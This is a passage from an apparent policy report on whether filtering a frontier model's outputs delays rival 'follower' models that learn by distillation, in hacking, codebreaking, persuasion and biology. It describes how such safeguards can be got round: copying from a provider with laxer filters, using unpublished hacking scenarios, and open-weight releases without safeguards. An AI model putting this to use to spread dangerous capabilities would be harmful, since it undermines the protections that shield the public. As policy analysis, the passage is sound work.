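Both explanations may be correct, but two models are too few to establish either. Writing exploits for a modern browser is among the hardest tasks that testers use, so a follower model that was somewhat behind at everything might do worst there even if nobody had blocked any answers. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also have different base models, and GLM-5.3 may be better at sticking with long tasks. It isn't clear how much hacking practice Kimi K3 had.

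Z.ai may also have filled the gap by copying from an OpenAI model. According to the advisory, it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. GPT-5.5 is very good at hacking, and OpenAI's filters may have let through some material that Anthropic's would have blocked. Comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 controls for the base model, but it still can't separate the effects of practice from those of copying.

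In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) compared GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, with its alleged teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, on ten hacking scenarios. The scenarios used real flaws that Lebovic and colleagues had found but not made public, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 did better overall than Opus 4.6, although the newest closed models beat it.

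If Opus 4.6 was the teacher, this contradicts the April memorandum's claim that distilled models fall short of the original. But ten scenarios are a small sample, and AISI later found that even GLM-5.2 fell behind Opus 4.6 on a long network attack. GLM-5.1 may have surpassed its teacher at finding and exploiting certain flaws without matching it at hacking in general.

### How long a delay?

Protecting a model's outputs probably delays followers only briefly in hacking. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had restricted its release. The delay may be longer for attacks on whole networks, where followers are still weak and good agent records are harder to replace.

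Protecting a model's outputs may or may not keep followers from learning codebreaking. A follower can check an attack on a small key almost instantly, but it has to come up with the attack first. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their methods secret, so another developer would have to find the attack independently, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

In AI research, practicing on complete projects takes so much computing power that a teacher's records could save a follower a lot of money. Persuasion falls between hacking and laboratory work, because a follower can use people's reactions instead of a teacher's grades if it pays for enough conversations.

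Output protection could matter longest in biology, but it can't protect everything there. A follower can learn established methods from publications. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only months behind on biology tasks, which suggests that blocking answers hasn't left a large gap in that kind of knowledge. Protection is more likely to keep followers from getting unpublished troubleshooting advice and the teacher's grades on new plans. Those grades are judgments rather than verified results, because the plans haven't been tested.

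That judgment stays scarce only as long as every company with a model that good protects it. If one developer released such a model with open weights and no effective safeguards, any follower could use it as a teacher and grader.
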